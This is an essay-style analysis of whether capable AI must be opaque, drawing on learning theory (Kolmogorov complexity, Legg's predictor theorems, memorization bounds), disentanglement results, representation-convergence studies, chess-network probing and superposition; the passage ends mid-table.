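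The same record is much weaker evidence that writing the knowledge by hand is impossible. At Cyc's average price, a billion rules would cost about 7 billion dollars, which a large company or a government could afford. They would also take about 67,000 person-years, and Cycorp's experience with bigger teams suggests that hiring 10,000 people would not get the work done in seven years. But that is a problem of organising people, and AI systems that write explicit rules or code could avoid it. Nobody knows whether a billion rules would be enough. Cyc grew from one million rules to 30 million without any sudden gain in ability, which might mean that the threshold is higher or that there isn't one.

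The argument that knowledge cannot be written by hand is strongest for perception and physical skill, where the main problem was that nobody knew what to write, not a lack of money. For facts that people can state in sentences, history shows little more than that writing them by hand has not been worth the cost so far.

That is enough to predict what companies will build, since a firm that wrote its AI by hand would fall behind firms that trained theirs. But it doesn't establish the first conclusion, that a capable AI is opaque whatever its builders make it from. That conclusion requires showing that any competent system needs more content than people could ever write, and no number of abandoned projects can show that.

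## How complex a good predictor has to be

A mathematical proof might establish premise 1 for every design, including untried ones. The closest results are about prediction, which is necessary for acting well.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

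Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $p$ is a program for it and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. No program can calculate $K$ for every string, because a search for the shortest program would encounter some that had run for a long time without finishing, and there is no general way to tell whether such a program will ever stop.

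In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal predictor. It gives every computable process $\nu$ that might be producing the data a starting weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, then adjusts the weights according to how well each process predicts the data. Its forecast is the weighted average of all their forecasts. Suppose the data begin 010101. One candidate repeats 01 forever, and another prints 010101 and then ones forever. If the second needs a program ten bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the first one's weight, so it hardly affects the forecast that the next bit is 0.

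This definition takes a few lines, and it comes with a strong guarantee. Let $h_t$ measure the gap between the predictor's forecast at step $t$ and the true probabilities, and let $\mu$ be the process that really produces the data. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives the bound

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[h_t] \le K(\mu) \ln 2$$

The predictor's total error, over an unlimited future, is at most proportional to the complexity of the process it is predicting. Hutter adds that for most processes, a number of errors proportional to that complexity is unavoidable. So a predictor that starts with no knowledge of a complicated world has to make many mistakes while learning about it.

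This is probably the most direct theoretical support for premise 1, but it depends on how complex the world is, which nobody has measured. If the laws of physics are simple, a short program could in principle generate the whole universe, including tires. But nobody could run that program, and specifying where the tires are in its output would take a very long description.

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because its weights depend on quantities that no program can calculate. That leaves open whether some computable predictor could be nearly as general and just as simple.

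### A sequence that defeats any predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, showed that a powerful general predictor must be complex. He considered programs that read a string of bits and guess the next one. Such a program learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong again. Legg set no limit on computing time, memory or data.

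The proof builds a sequence to defeat any given predictor. Run the predictor before it has seen anything and write down the opposite of its guess. Show it that bit, write down the opposite of its next guess, and continue forever. Take a toy predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie:

| Bits so far | Count | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
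| none | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | more ones | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | more ones | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | tie | 0 | 1 |

The sequence is 101010…, which a child could continue, but the toy predictor gets every bit wrong. A programmer could add a rule that if there are at least two bits so far and they have always alternated, the predictor should expect them to keep alternating. The same procedure then produces 1001101010…, and the improved predictor gets every bit of that sequence wrong.

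The next step compares sizes. A program that writes the defeating sequence $\omega$ needs only a copy of the predictor $p$ and a few fixed instructions for running it and flipping its guesses. If those instructions take $c$ bits, then

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

Now suppose $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity $n$ or less. It cannot learn $\omega$, so $K(\omega)$ must be greater than $n$, and therefore

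$$K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must have a complexity of about a million bits. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a procedure can compute which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and make that the next bit of the sequence, so the predictor does no better than chance.

Legg also showed that a predictor of about this size exists. It runs every program of up to $n$ bits side by side and copies one whose output has matched the data so far. To wait for the right number of programs, it needs a count of those that go on producing output forever. Writing that count down takes about $n$ bits, which is nearly all of the predictor's complexity. The count is information about computer programs and contains no facts about tires or anything else in the world.

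Applying Legg's theorem to everyday knowledge is risky, because the theorem covers a predictor that must learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, and the hard ones are very unusual. Legg also proved that one short, fixed program can learn any sequence whose $n$-th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute, however complex the sequence is. The program is impractically slow, but the theorem doesn't limit how slow a predictor can be. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a large predictor. If a computer could simulate the events an AI has to predict within the very loose limit of $2^n$ steps for the $n$-th bit, the theorem would put no useful lower limit on the AI's size.

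The bound applies only to a program before it has read any data. A short program can store any amount of what it reads afterwards, so the theorem doesn't directly limit learned content.

### Power that nobody can prove

Legg's second result limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. Any consistent system of axioms and rules that is rich enough to express claims about predictors has a threshold of complexity. For $n$ above that threshold, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, even though such predictors exist. Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, which is about the size of a sentence stored as plain text.

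The proof uses a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor has this ability, then prints that predictor. The program is short because it needs only a description of the axioms and the number $n$, and writing down $n$ takes only about 20 bits even when $n$ is a million. If the search succeeded, this short program would print the predictor, so the predictor's complexity would be low. But by the first theorem, its complexity must be at least about $n$. For large $n$ this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds.

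Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That fits how engineers build language models, but the guarantee in question is extremely demanding. Weaker guarantees can be proved, and Legg proved one for the short, slow program. The result also has little to do with opacity, since engineers could understand every part of a predictor and still have no proof of how powerful it was.

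### From a short algorithm to noise

Cole Wyeth applied Legg's first theorem to language models in May 2025, in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. People care about how a model performs after training. A trained model can pick up new patterns from the text a user gives it, and the predictor that does this is the whole model, including its weights. On this reading, the bound applies to the trained model, not to the short program that started the training.

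This avoids the problem that Legg's bound doesn't account for what a program learns from data, but the other problem remains. Nobody has shown that a trained model can learn every sequence up to a high complexity, and a model that handles only the sequences people care about might be much simpler. So the theorem supports but doesn't prove Wyeth's picture, in which a short "kernel" grows into something that looks like noise.

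Wyeth is right that a perfectly compressed file looks random, but the right program can still make it readable. A compressed encyclopedia, for example, looks like noise until a program turns it back into English. People also have the program that runs a trained network, but it turns the weights into predictions, not articles. The weights are hard to read because people lack a suitable decoder, and compression theory doesn't rule one out.

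Wyeth's third support is a theorem that Manuel Blum proved in 1967. It shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. A reader commenting under Wyeth's post sketched how this can happen. Suppose a task involves simulating a list of programs, with by far the most time going to those at the top. At size 5, the first might get 65,536 steps, the second 16, and the remaining three 4, 2 and 1. A solver that stores the first program's result in a table can skip nearly all the work. A solver that stores the first two results does better still at larger sizes, and so on without end.

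Each faster solver is longer because it contains a bigger table of facts that it did not compute. Mathematicians built the problem to behave this way, and no one has shown that predicting the everyday world resembles it. If intelligence were like this, there would be no neat final algorithm, only an endless series of larger ones. The theorem proves that the tables exist, but not that anyone could fill them in. Such a table would be easy to read, since each entry records what a specific numbered program did.

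### Why rare facts have to be stored

None of these theorems uses facts about the actual world. Work on memorization starts from the long tail in real data, where a few kinds of thing appear very often and a great many appear once or never. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treated a dataset as a mixture of such kinds, such as photographs of birds divided by species, viewpoint and setting.

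One of Feldman's cases has 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training examples, and the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. The most common kind makes up about 9% of the data, and the rarest appears 0.09 times on average. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind.

Some of these lone examples come from kinds so rare that they will hardly ever appear again, so remembering them is useless. Others come from kinds that each make up about one in 50,000 cases, and there are enough of those kinds that ignoring them all would cause many errors. The learner can't tell from a single example which sort it is, so the most accurate policy is to remember all of them. Feldman counts a label as memorized if the learner gets it right after training on the example but probably wouldn't have without it. In this case, a learner that failed to fit the lone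 examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error rate is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

The argument assumes that the learner can't work out the label of a rare kind from everything else it has seen. If a general rule covers the rare case, the learner doesn't need to memorize it.

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result for a task modelled on next-word prediction. Any learner close to the best possible accuracy on that task must store nearly everything about a large share of its examples, including details that don't matter. For example, nobody can tell from one photograph of an unfamiliar bird on a mossy branch whether the moss helps identify the bird, so a careful learner stores that detail too.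 A second photograph of the same kind of bird, on bare rock, would let the learner drop it.

More data therefore reduces what a model has to store. Brown and colleagues showed that, for some of their tasks, an exponentially smaller model would do if it had enough examples. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) calculates how fast the amount stored can shrink. In one problem, doubling the number of examples of a kind roughly halves the surplus detail a learner must keep. In another, the surplus falls exponentially as examples are added. So part of a model's size may be due to a shortage of data rather than the complexity of the world.

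These proofs concern simplified problems, and the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far they apply to more typical datasets. If they do apply, premise 1 is too narrow because it covers only regularities, and an accurate system also has to store a great many individual facts.

### How much a parameter holds

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues measured how much language models can store in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on invented facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". They drew the answers at random so the models had no pattern to exploit, and looked for the smallest model that could learn every fact perfectly.

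The largest set Basareh and colleagues used had 49,920 facts. With 16,640 possible answers, each fact carries about 14 bits, or roughly 700,000 bits in all. The smallest model that learned them had about 320,000 parameters, so each parameter held about 2.2 bits. For the six largest sets, the figure was between 2.04 and 2.19 and seemed to be levelling off. They stress that capacity grows much faster than earlier work suggested, but that finding leaves out the table that stores a row of numbers for each name, which made up 99% of the parameters in the largest model.

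Other set-ups give different figures. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on random strings memorized about 3.6 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. Morris and colleagues also found that storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised its capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Most of the bits in a network's file therefore don't hold memorized data.

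At two bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold about 350 billion bits, or 44 gigabytes. At 25 bytes a rule, that is equivalent to 1.75 billion Cyc rules, nearly 60 times what Cyc's staff wrote. Writing them at Cyc's average cost per rule would take about 12 billion dollars. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, it would take over 100 billion dollars and about a million person-years. These amounts are enormous, but they don't show that people could never write that much. The estimates are also extrapolated from very small models, and they are of how much a model can hold, not how much it needs to be competent.

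Patterns in the facts reduce how much a predictor has to store. Basareh and colleagues found that smaller models were enough when the facts followed rules, for example when every "A is B's sibling" came with "B is A's sibling". Cyc's rule about biological groups saved effort in the same way.

Other facts follow no rule. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of an institution's founding year. Someone who knows only that it lies between 1500 and 2025 is missing about 9 bits, which reasoning can't supply. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to test models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each equal gain took several times as many parameters. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one real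 work of a computer scientist whose papers had been cited 10 to 50 times.

Li also checked whether newer models store more facts for their size. Among 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By Li's account, reasoning and other general skills have improved at a given size, and a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard benchmarks.

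The evidence for premise 1, that competence takes an enormous amount of content, is strongest for obscure facts, but a system doesn't need to keep those in its weights, because it can look them up in a reference work that people can also read. The evidence is weaker for general skills, which fit into less and less space. By the same rough conversion as before, 7 billion parameters can hold about as much as 70 million rules, only slightly more than twice what Cyc contained. If that is even roughly right, a shortage of rules was not the main reason Cyc fell short of general intelligence. But the conversion may well be misleading, because nobody knows how to count the bits in a skill the way one can for a list of random facts.

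### Large but readable, small but unreadable

Even if premise 1 is entirely true, a system's size is weak evidence of whether people can read it. A table of 10,000 founding years is nearly incompressible, and the column of years alone would look like random digits. With the institutions' names beside the years, anyone can use the table. The English Wikipedia is much larger and people can read it too, although it is full of facts that nobody could derive from the rest.

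AlphaZero, by contrast, has a low Kolmogorov complexity, far below that of an encyclopedia. It learned without any human games, so a short program containing the rules, the training code and the random seed would reproduce its weights exactly on the same hardware. But anyone who ran the program would get tens of millions of numbers and no indication of what any of them stood for.

Legg's theorem, the memorization results and the bits-per-parameter figures measure amounts of information, not how easily people can interpret it. The argument has to rely on premises 3 and 4 for any conclusion about opacity.

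## Why learned concepts come without labels

John Wentworth (2022) argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the names in every node of a textbook causal graph come from the person who drew it and play no part in the calculations. Those names make premise 3 look like a problem only for neural networks.

### Names that the mathematics ignores

Wentworth's example is a graph in the style of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal graphs. The season affects how much it rains and how often the sprinkler runs. Either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. With a letter for each node, the whole model is

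$$P(a,b,c,d,e) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid a)\,P(d \mid b,c)\,P(e \mid d)$$

A computer needs only this formula and a table of numbers for each factor. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep. The season ($a$) affects the temperature of his room ($b$) and how much he exercises ($c$). Both affect how well he sleeps ($d$), which affects how much work he does the next day ($e$). So the program would work just as well if its variables had random strings for names. Wentworth thinks that working out what the variables mean would then be the same task people face with a neural network, where a typical success is finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees and nothing else.

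Names can even mislead. A reader who sees a node called "tree" may assume it tracks trees, but checking this takes as much work as checking an unnamed neuron. Wentworth suggested that we may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because at least nobody thinks they can read one.

His argument is weaker for nodes that people measure. If the "rain" node takes its values from a rain gauge, the gauge ties the node to rain regardless of the rest of the graph. The problem arises with hidden nodes, whose values nobody supplies. An AI that learns about the world from pixels or text receives measurements only of those, so its nodes for rain and tires would be hidden.

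A commenter under the post raised a different objection, that people who build with explicit causal graphs already know the algorithm that draws conclusions from them, which is separate from the graphs' content. The commenter argued that researchers would rightly celebrate finding such an algorithm running on a huge graph inside a neural network, even if they couldn't read the graph. Knowing the algorithm is a real advantage, but it makes the system's reasoning easier to follow, while premise 3 is about the system's content.

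### Five parts or a trillion

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes agreed with the argument but thought the title went too far. Suppose a problem takes $N$ unlabelled parameters with deep learning and $M$ with probabilistic programming, in which people write models as programs that contain random choices. Byrnes finds it plausible that $M$ is much smaller than $N$. If $M$ is 5 and $N$ is 5,000, the deep learning model is obviously harder to read. If $M$ is a trillion and $N$ is a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but people can't read either model. Byrnes suggested a milder title, to the effect that systems built on logic or probability can be giant inscrutable messes too.

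A thousandfold difference in the number of parts to label matters only if labelling the smaller number is feasible. At an hour per label, 5,000 parts would take one person two and a half years, but a trillion would take 500 million person-years, so it makes no practical difference that a quadrillion would take a thousand times longer. The difference would matter if a machine could find and check each label for a hundredth of a cent. Labelling a trillion parts would then cost $100 million, which several AI companies could easily pay, while labelling a quadrillion would cost $100 billion, which is more than all but a few organisations of any kind could pay.

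Byrnes expects that a probabilistic model that matched human intelligence would have billions of unlabelled nodes, but some people who build program-like models disagree.

### Whether the domain is to blame

1a3orn goes further in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, arguing that language models are hard to interpret because of what they learn about, not because they are made of matrices. Vision networks form detectors for lines and curves, then for eyes, then for faces, because images contain such things. Text can describe anything that exists, once existed or could never exist. A model that predicts all of it has to encode an understanding of the whole world, and 1a3orn expects any such encoding to be hard to interpret.

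In support, 1a3orn cites cases where researchers interpreted matrices. They fully worked out how some small networks solved simple tasks, found neurons for Pokémon and for Catholicism, and edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These cases show that matrices are not impossible to interpret.

The post also makes a prediction. It concerns perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are:

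$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\bar{L}}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average loss per token. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. 1a3orn predicts "with high confidence" that any model that matches the perplexity of transformers will also present "great initial interpretive difficulty". 1a3orn also thinks it obvious that no such model would be simpler, but does not claim that all of them would be equally hard to read.

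A model would refute the prediction if it trained on the same text, reached the same perplexity on passages outside its training data, and had parts that people could name without a long research effort. To test whether the names describe what the parts do, testers could pick parts at random, use each part's name to predict how it will respond to new text, and check the predictions. People could disagree about what counts as "great" or "initial", so comparing two models would be a sharper test. If both had the same training text and the same perplexity, but people could label one ten times faster, then format would matter as well as domain.

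Chess gives some reason to think that the format of a network's knowledge, and not only its content, makes it hard to read. Stockfish's old evaluation and the network that replaced it both evaluated chess positions, but players could read only the old one. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the network also played better and so may contain knowledge that is harder to understand. AlphaZero's weights show that even what a network learns about a small domain can be hard to read. Networks also store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, and that obstacle is at least partly due to the format.

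1a3orn compares people who complain about inscrutable matrices to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, from which Johannes Kepler soon derived the laws of planetary motion. But Brahe's tables recorded which planet he had observed and when, and Kepler would have got much less out of the numbers without those labels.

### What the data leave undecided

In a disentangled representation, each property has its own internal number. A system that represented tires this way would have one number for brightness and another for size, so its parts would be readable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee such a representation.

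A case with two variables shows why. Suppose that pictures of tires differ only in brightness, $z_1$, and size, $z_2$. The two vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so a plot of many tires would be a round cloud with no preferred direction. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

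$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Because $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the new numbers have the same distribution as the old ones and are also independent. A fairly bright tire of average size has $z = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0.71, 0.71)$.

One network could draw tires from $z_1$ and $z_2$, and another could draw them from $u_1$ and $u_2$ by first rotating the axes back. Both would produce the same pictures equally often, so we couldn't tell them apart from any amount of unlabelled data. But no single number in the second network represents brightness, because raising $u_1$ makes a tire brighter and larger, while raising $u_2$ makes it brighter and smaller. Rotating the axes by any other angle would also mix the two properties, except for quarter turns, which only swap them or reverse their signs, so essentially only one of the infinitely many equivalent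 versions is readable.

The theorem holds for two or more independent factors. It also holds for distributions that aren't round, such as uniform ones, where the scrambling is more complicated than a rotation. In every case, infinitely many re-encodings leave the distribution unchanged while making each new number depend on every factor.

Learners can get round this only if their designers build in assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that statisticians can recover independent factors that mix linearly if at most one of them follows a bell curve. Video can also help, because a designer may know how the factors in one frame relate to those in the next. Locatello and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out success in practice, since the real world may have structure that designers could exploit with suitable assumptions.

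They also tested the assumptions built into the leading methods of the time by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each, 50 random starting points and seven collections of simple pictures, such as toy cars and coloured shapes. The random starting point and the choice of settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models were well disentangled, but apparently nobody could identify them without the true labels. Disentangled models also didn't seem to need less data to learn later tasks. If that holds generally, engineers who care only about performance have little reason to train models to have readable parts.

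The theorem is less of an obstacle to labels that people attach afterwards. In the tire example, someone with a few pictures marked "bright" and "dim" could average the network's internal numbers for each group and find that brightness increases along the direction (0.71, 0.71). The network already contained this information, spread across two numbers. To find it, the person had to already have the concept of brightness and some examples of it.

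### Natural abstractions

Attaching labels would be much easier if learners tended to arrive at concepts that people already have, and Wentworth thinks they may. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in 2021, starts from the idea that most of the detail in any object makes no difference at a distance, and that the detail that does matter fits into a short summary. He proposed that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of learners would settle on roughly the same ones.

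A tire contains more than $10^{26}$ atoms, but almost everything that happens at the other end of the street depends on them only through the tire's size, shape, colour, pressure and a few other quantities. If $X$ is the complete state of the tire, $Y$ is anything far away and $f(X)$ is the summary, the hypothesis is that a short $f$ exists for which

$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X))$$

A person and a neural network would then both have reason to learn $f(X)$, because the rest of $X$ wouldn't help either of them predict anything. Premise 3 would still be true when training ended, but most of the missing labels would be ordinary words.

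This formula determines which information a learner keeps but not how the learner encodes it, since any reversible re-encoding of $f(X)$ predicts $Y$ just as well. For example, the rotated numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ summarise a tire as well as brightness and size do. Two learners could therefore keep the same information and still differ in every part that a reader would try to name. They could also agree with each other but not with people, if both kept distinctions that people ignore.

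### Whether networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the best-known claim that networks do converge. They argued that as networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even if one trains on images and another on text, because both are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, so they compare how each one arranges the same items. They might show 1,024 photographs to a vision network and give the matching captions to a language model. For each item, they list the ten nearest neighbours inside each network and count how many appear on both lists. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. Rotating a network's axes leaves each item's neighbours unchanged, so this test can detect agreement despite the ambiguity in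 the tire example. However, researchers can't use it to find out which numbers stand for what.

Global measures instead use the similarities between all pairs of items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores on these measures can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks use more numbers for each item, which leaves more room for chance resemblance. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

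To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, measured the remaining similarity, and counted only similarity above that level. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a widely used global measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. The correction lowered this to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as networks become more capable, they become more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in the distances between those things. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

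Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the correction for picking the best layers can itself remove a global trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

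*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. By CKA, the similarity measure that Gröger and colleagues found easy to inflate, models with random, untrained weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Untrained networks of similar design probably resemble each other because they do little more than pass on the same input. But a score of 0.6 between trained models can't count as evidence of shared concepts when networks that have learned nothing score higher. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that two networks' internal patterns can correlate without standing for the same thing, and that finding out what they stand for requires looking at how each system uses them.

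The finding that networks agree about neighbours has held up best in these disputes, and it would help somewhat with labelling. If a network places an unfamiliar picture among captioned pictures of tires, the picture is probably of a tire. But this labels the picture, not any part of the network. The networks may also agree because they all absorbed human concepts from their training data, since people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. In that case, their agreement would be little evidence of what a learner finds on its own.

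### Human concepts in chess networks

AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned chess entirely from games against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in its network with linear probes. A probe is a small formula that tries to calculate a concept, such as king safety, from the network's internal numbers $z$:

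$$g(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the result on 30,000 others, leaving the network unchanged. They repeated this for each concept at every layer and at many stages of training. The concepts included the terms of an older Stockfish evaluation and 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

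Probes could recover many of these concepts, at least in part. They typically did badly on the raw board and on the network until about 32,000 of its million training steps, then improved quickly. So training had made human concepts easier for probes to recover from AlphaZero's network. This is probably the best evidence that a learner can arrive at human concepts independently, but chess may be a favourable case, since its rules make material and king safety important.

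The match also weakened in places as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network and then harder again. Stockfish's measure of material, the total value of each side's pieces, followed the same pattern in the later layers after about 100,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues say their results are far from a complete understanding of the system.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop in a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed it for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. The probes were also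 less accurate on Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. For example, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games differ from the ones people think in. That may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the last layers, which have to produce a move, drop information that earlier layers have already used. In AlphaZero, most concepts stayed about equally readable through the later layers, so the decline in readability may be specific to the network they studied or to the way they probed it.

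More basically, probes can find only the concepts people think to look for. A probe can show that a network has learned the concept of king safety, for example, but not what other concepts it has learned.

### Teaching concepts that have no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from its search through possible moves. In a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rated lower, and recorded the network's internal numbers at each step. They then looked for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

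$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ comes from the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ from a worse one. Such a vector picks out something that the better plan has more of all the way through, or at least never less of. With the inequality reversed, it picks out something that the better plan avoids. To favour sophisticated ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

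Many of these vectors captured nothing useful, or something that players already knew. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues collected positions that illustrated each vector. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. To find which of the remaining vectors were new to players, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct each one better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

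Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, without seeing names for them, and had about four puzzles per concept in each phase.

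| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because 8 gains and 2 losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than reported. The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for odd moves in general, though they think this less likely with professional players.

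In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would press the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. Another concept has no name, and they admit that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. They did show that its vector was related to known ideas such as gaining space, and one grandmaster went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two of four new ones.

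People can therefore learn a concept they have no word for, if they can study examples of it. But a player who finds AlphaZero's move more often still can't say what the vector stands for, and might not notice if it stood for something slightly different from what they had learned. Learning this way was also slow. Some of the best players in the world spent hours on 13 concepts from a network that plays only chess, and made no progress on 5 of them.

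## How much of a trained network can be read

For small enough networks premise 4 is false, because researchers have read some of them completely. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer with about 200,000 parameters that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them. They worked out its algorithm. The network represents a number $a$ by the sines and cosines of a few angles $2\pi k a/113$, as if it marked the number on several dials that turn at different speeds. It combines the dials for $a$ and $b$ using

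$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and the matching formula for sines, then scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}$$

Every term equals 1 when $c$ is right and is smaller when $c$ is wrong. To test this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's activity. The network failed when they removed the handful of frequencies in the formula and still worked when they kept only those. The task has just 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113), so they could check all of them.

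Language models are much harder to read. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied one grammatical behavior of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They traced how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found 26 attention heads (components that move information between words) that are mainly responsible for this completion, but couldn't account for everything those heads did.

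### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for the difficulty is superposition, in which features (properties of the input that a network represents internally) share neurons.

Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and needs to record whether a text is in French, whether it is about tires and whether it is a contract. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

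$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The network stores a text by adding up the directions of the features present in it. A later layer recovers feature $i$ by taking the dot product of this sum with $w_i$ and replacing any negative result with zero.

| Features present | Values of A and B | Recovered: French, tires, contract |
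|---|---|---|
| French | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tires | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
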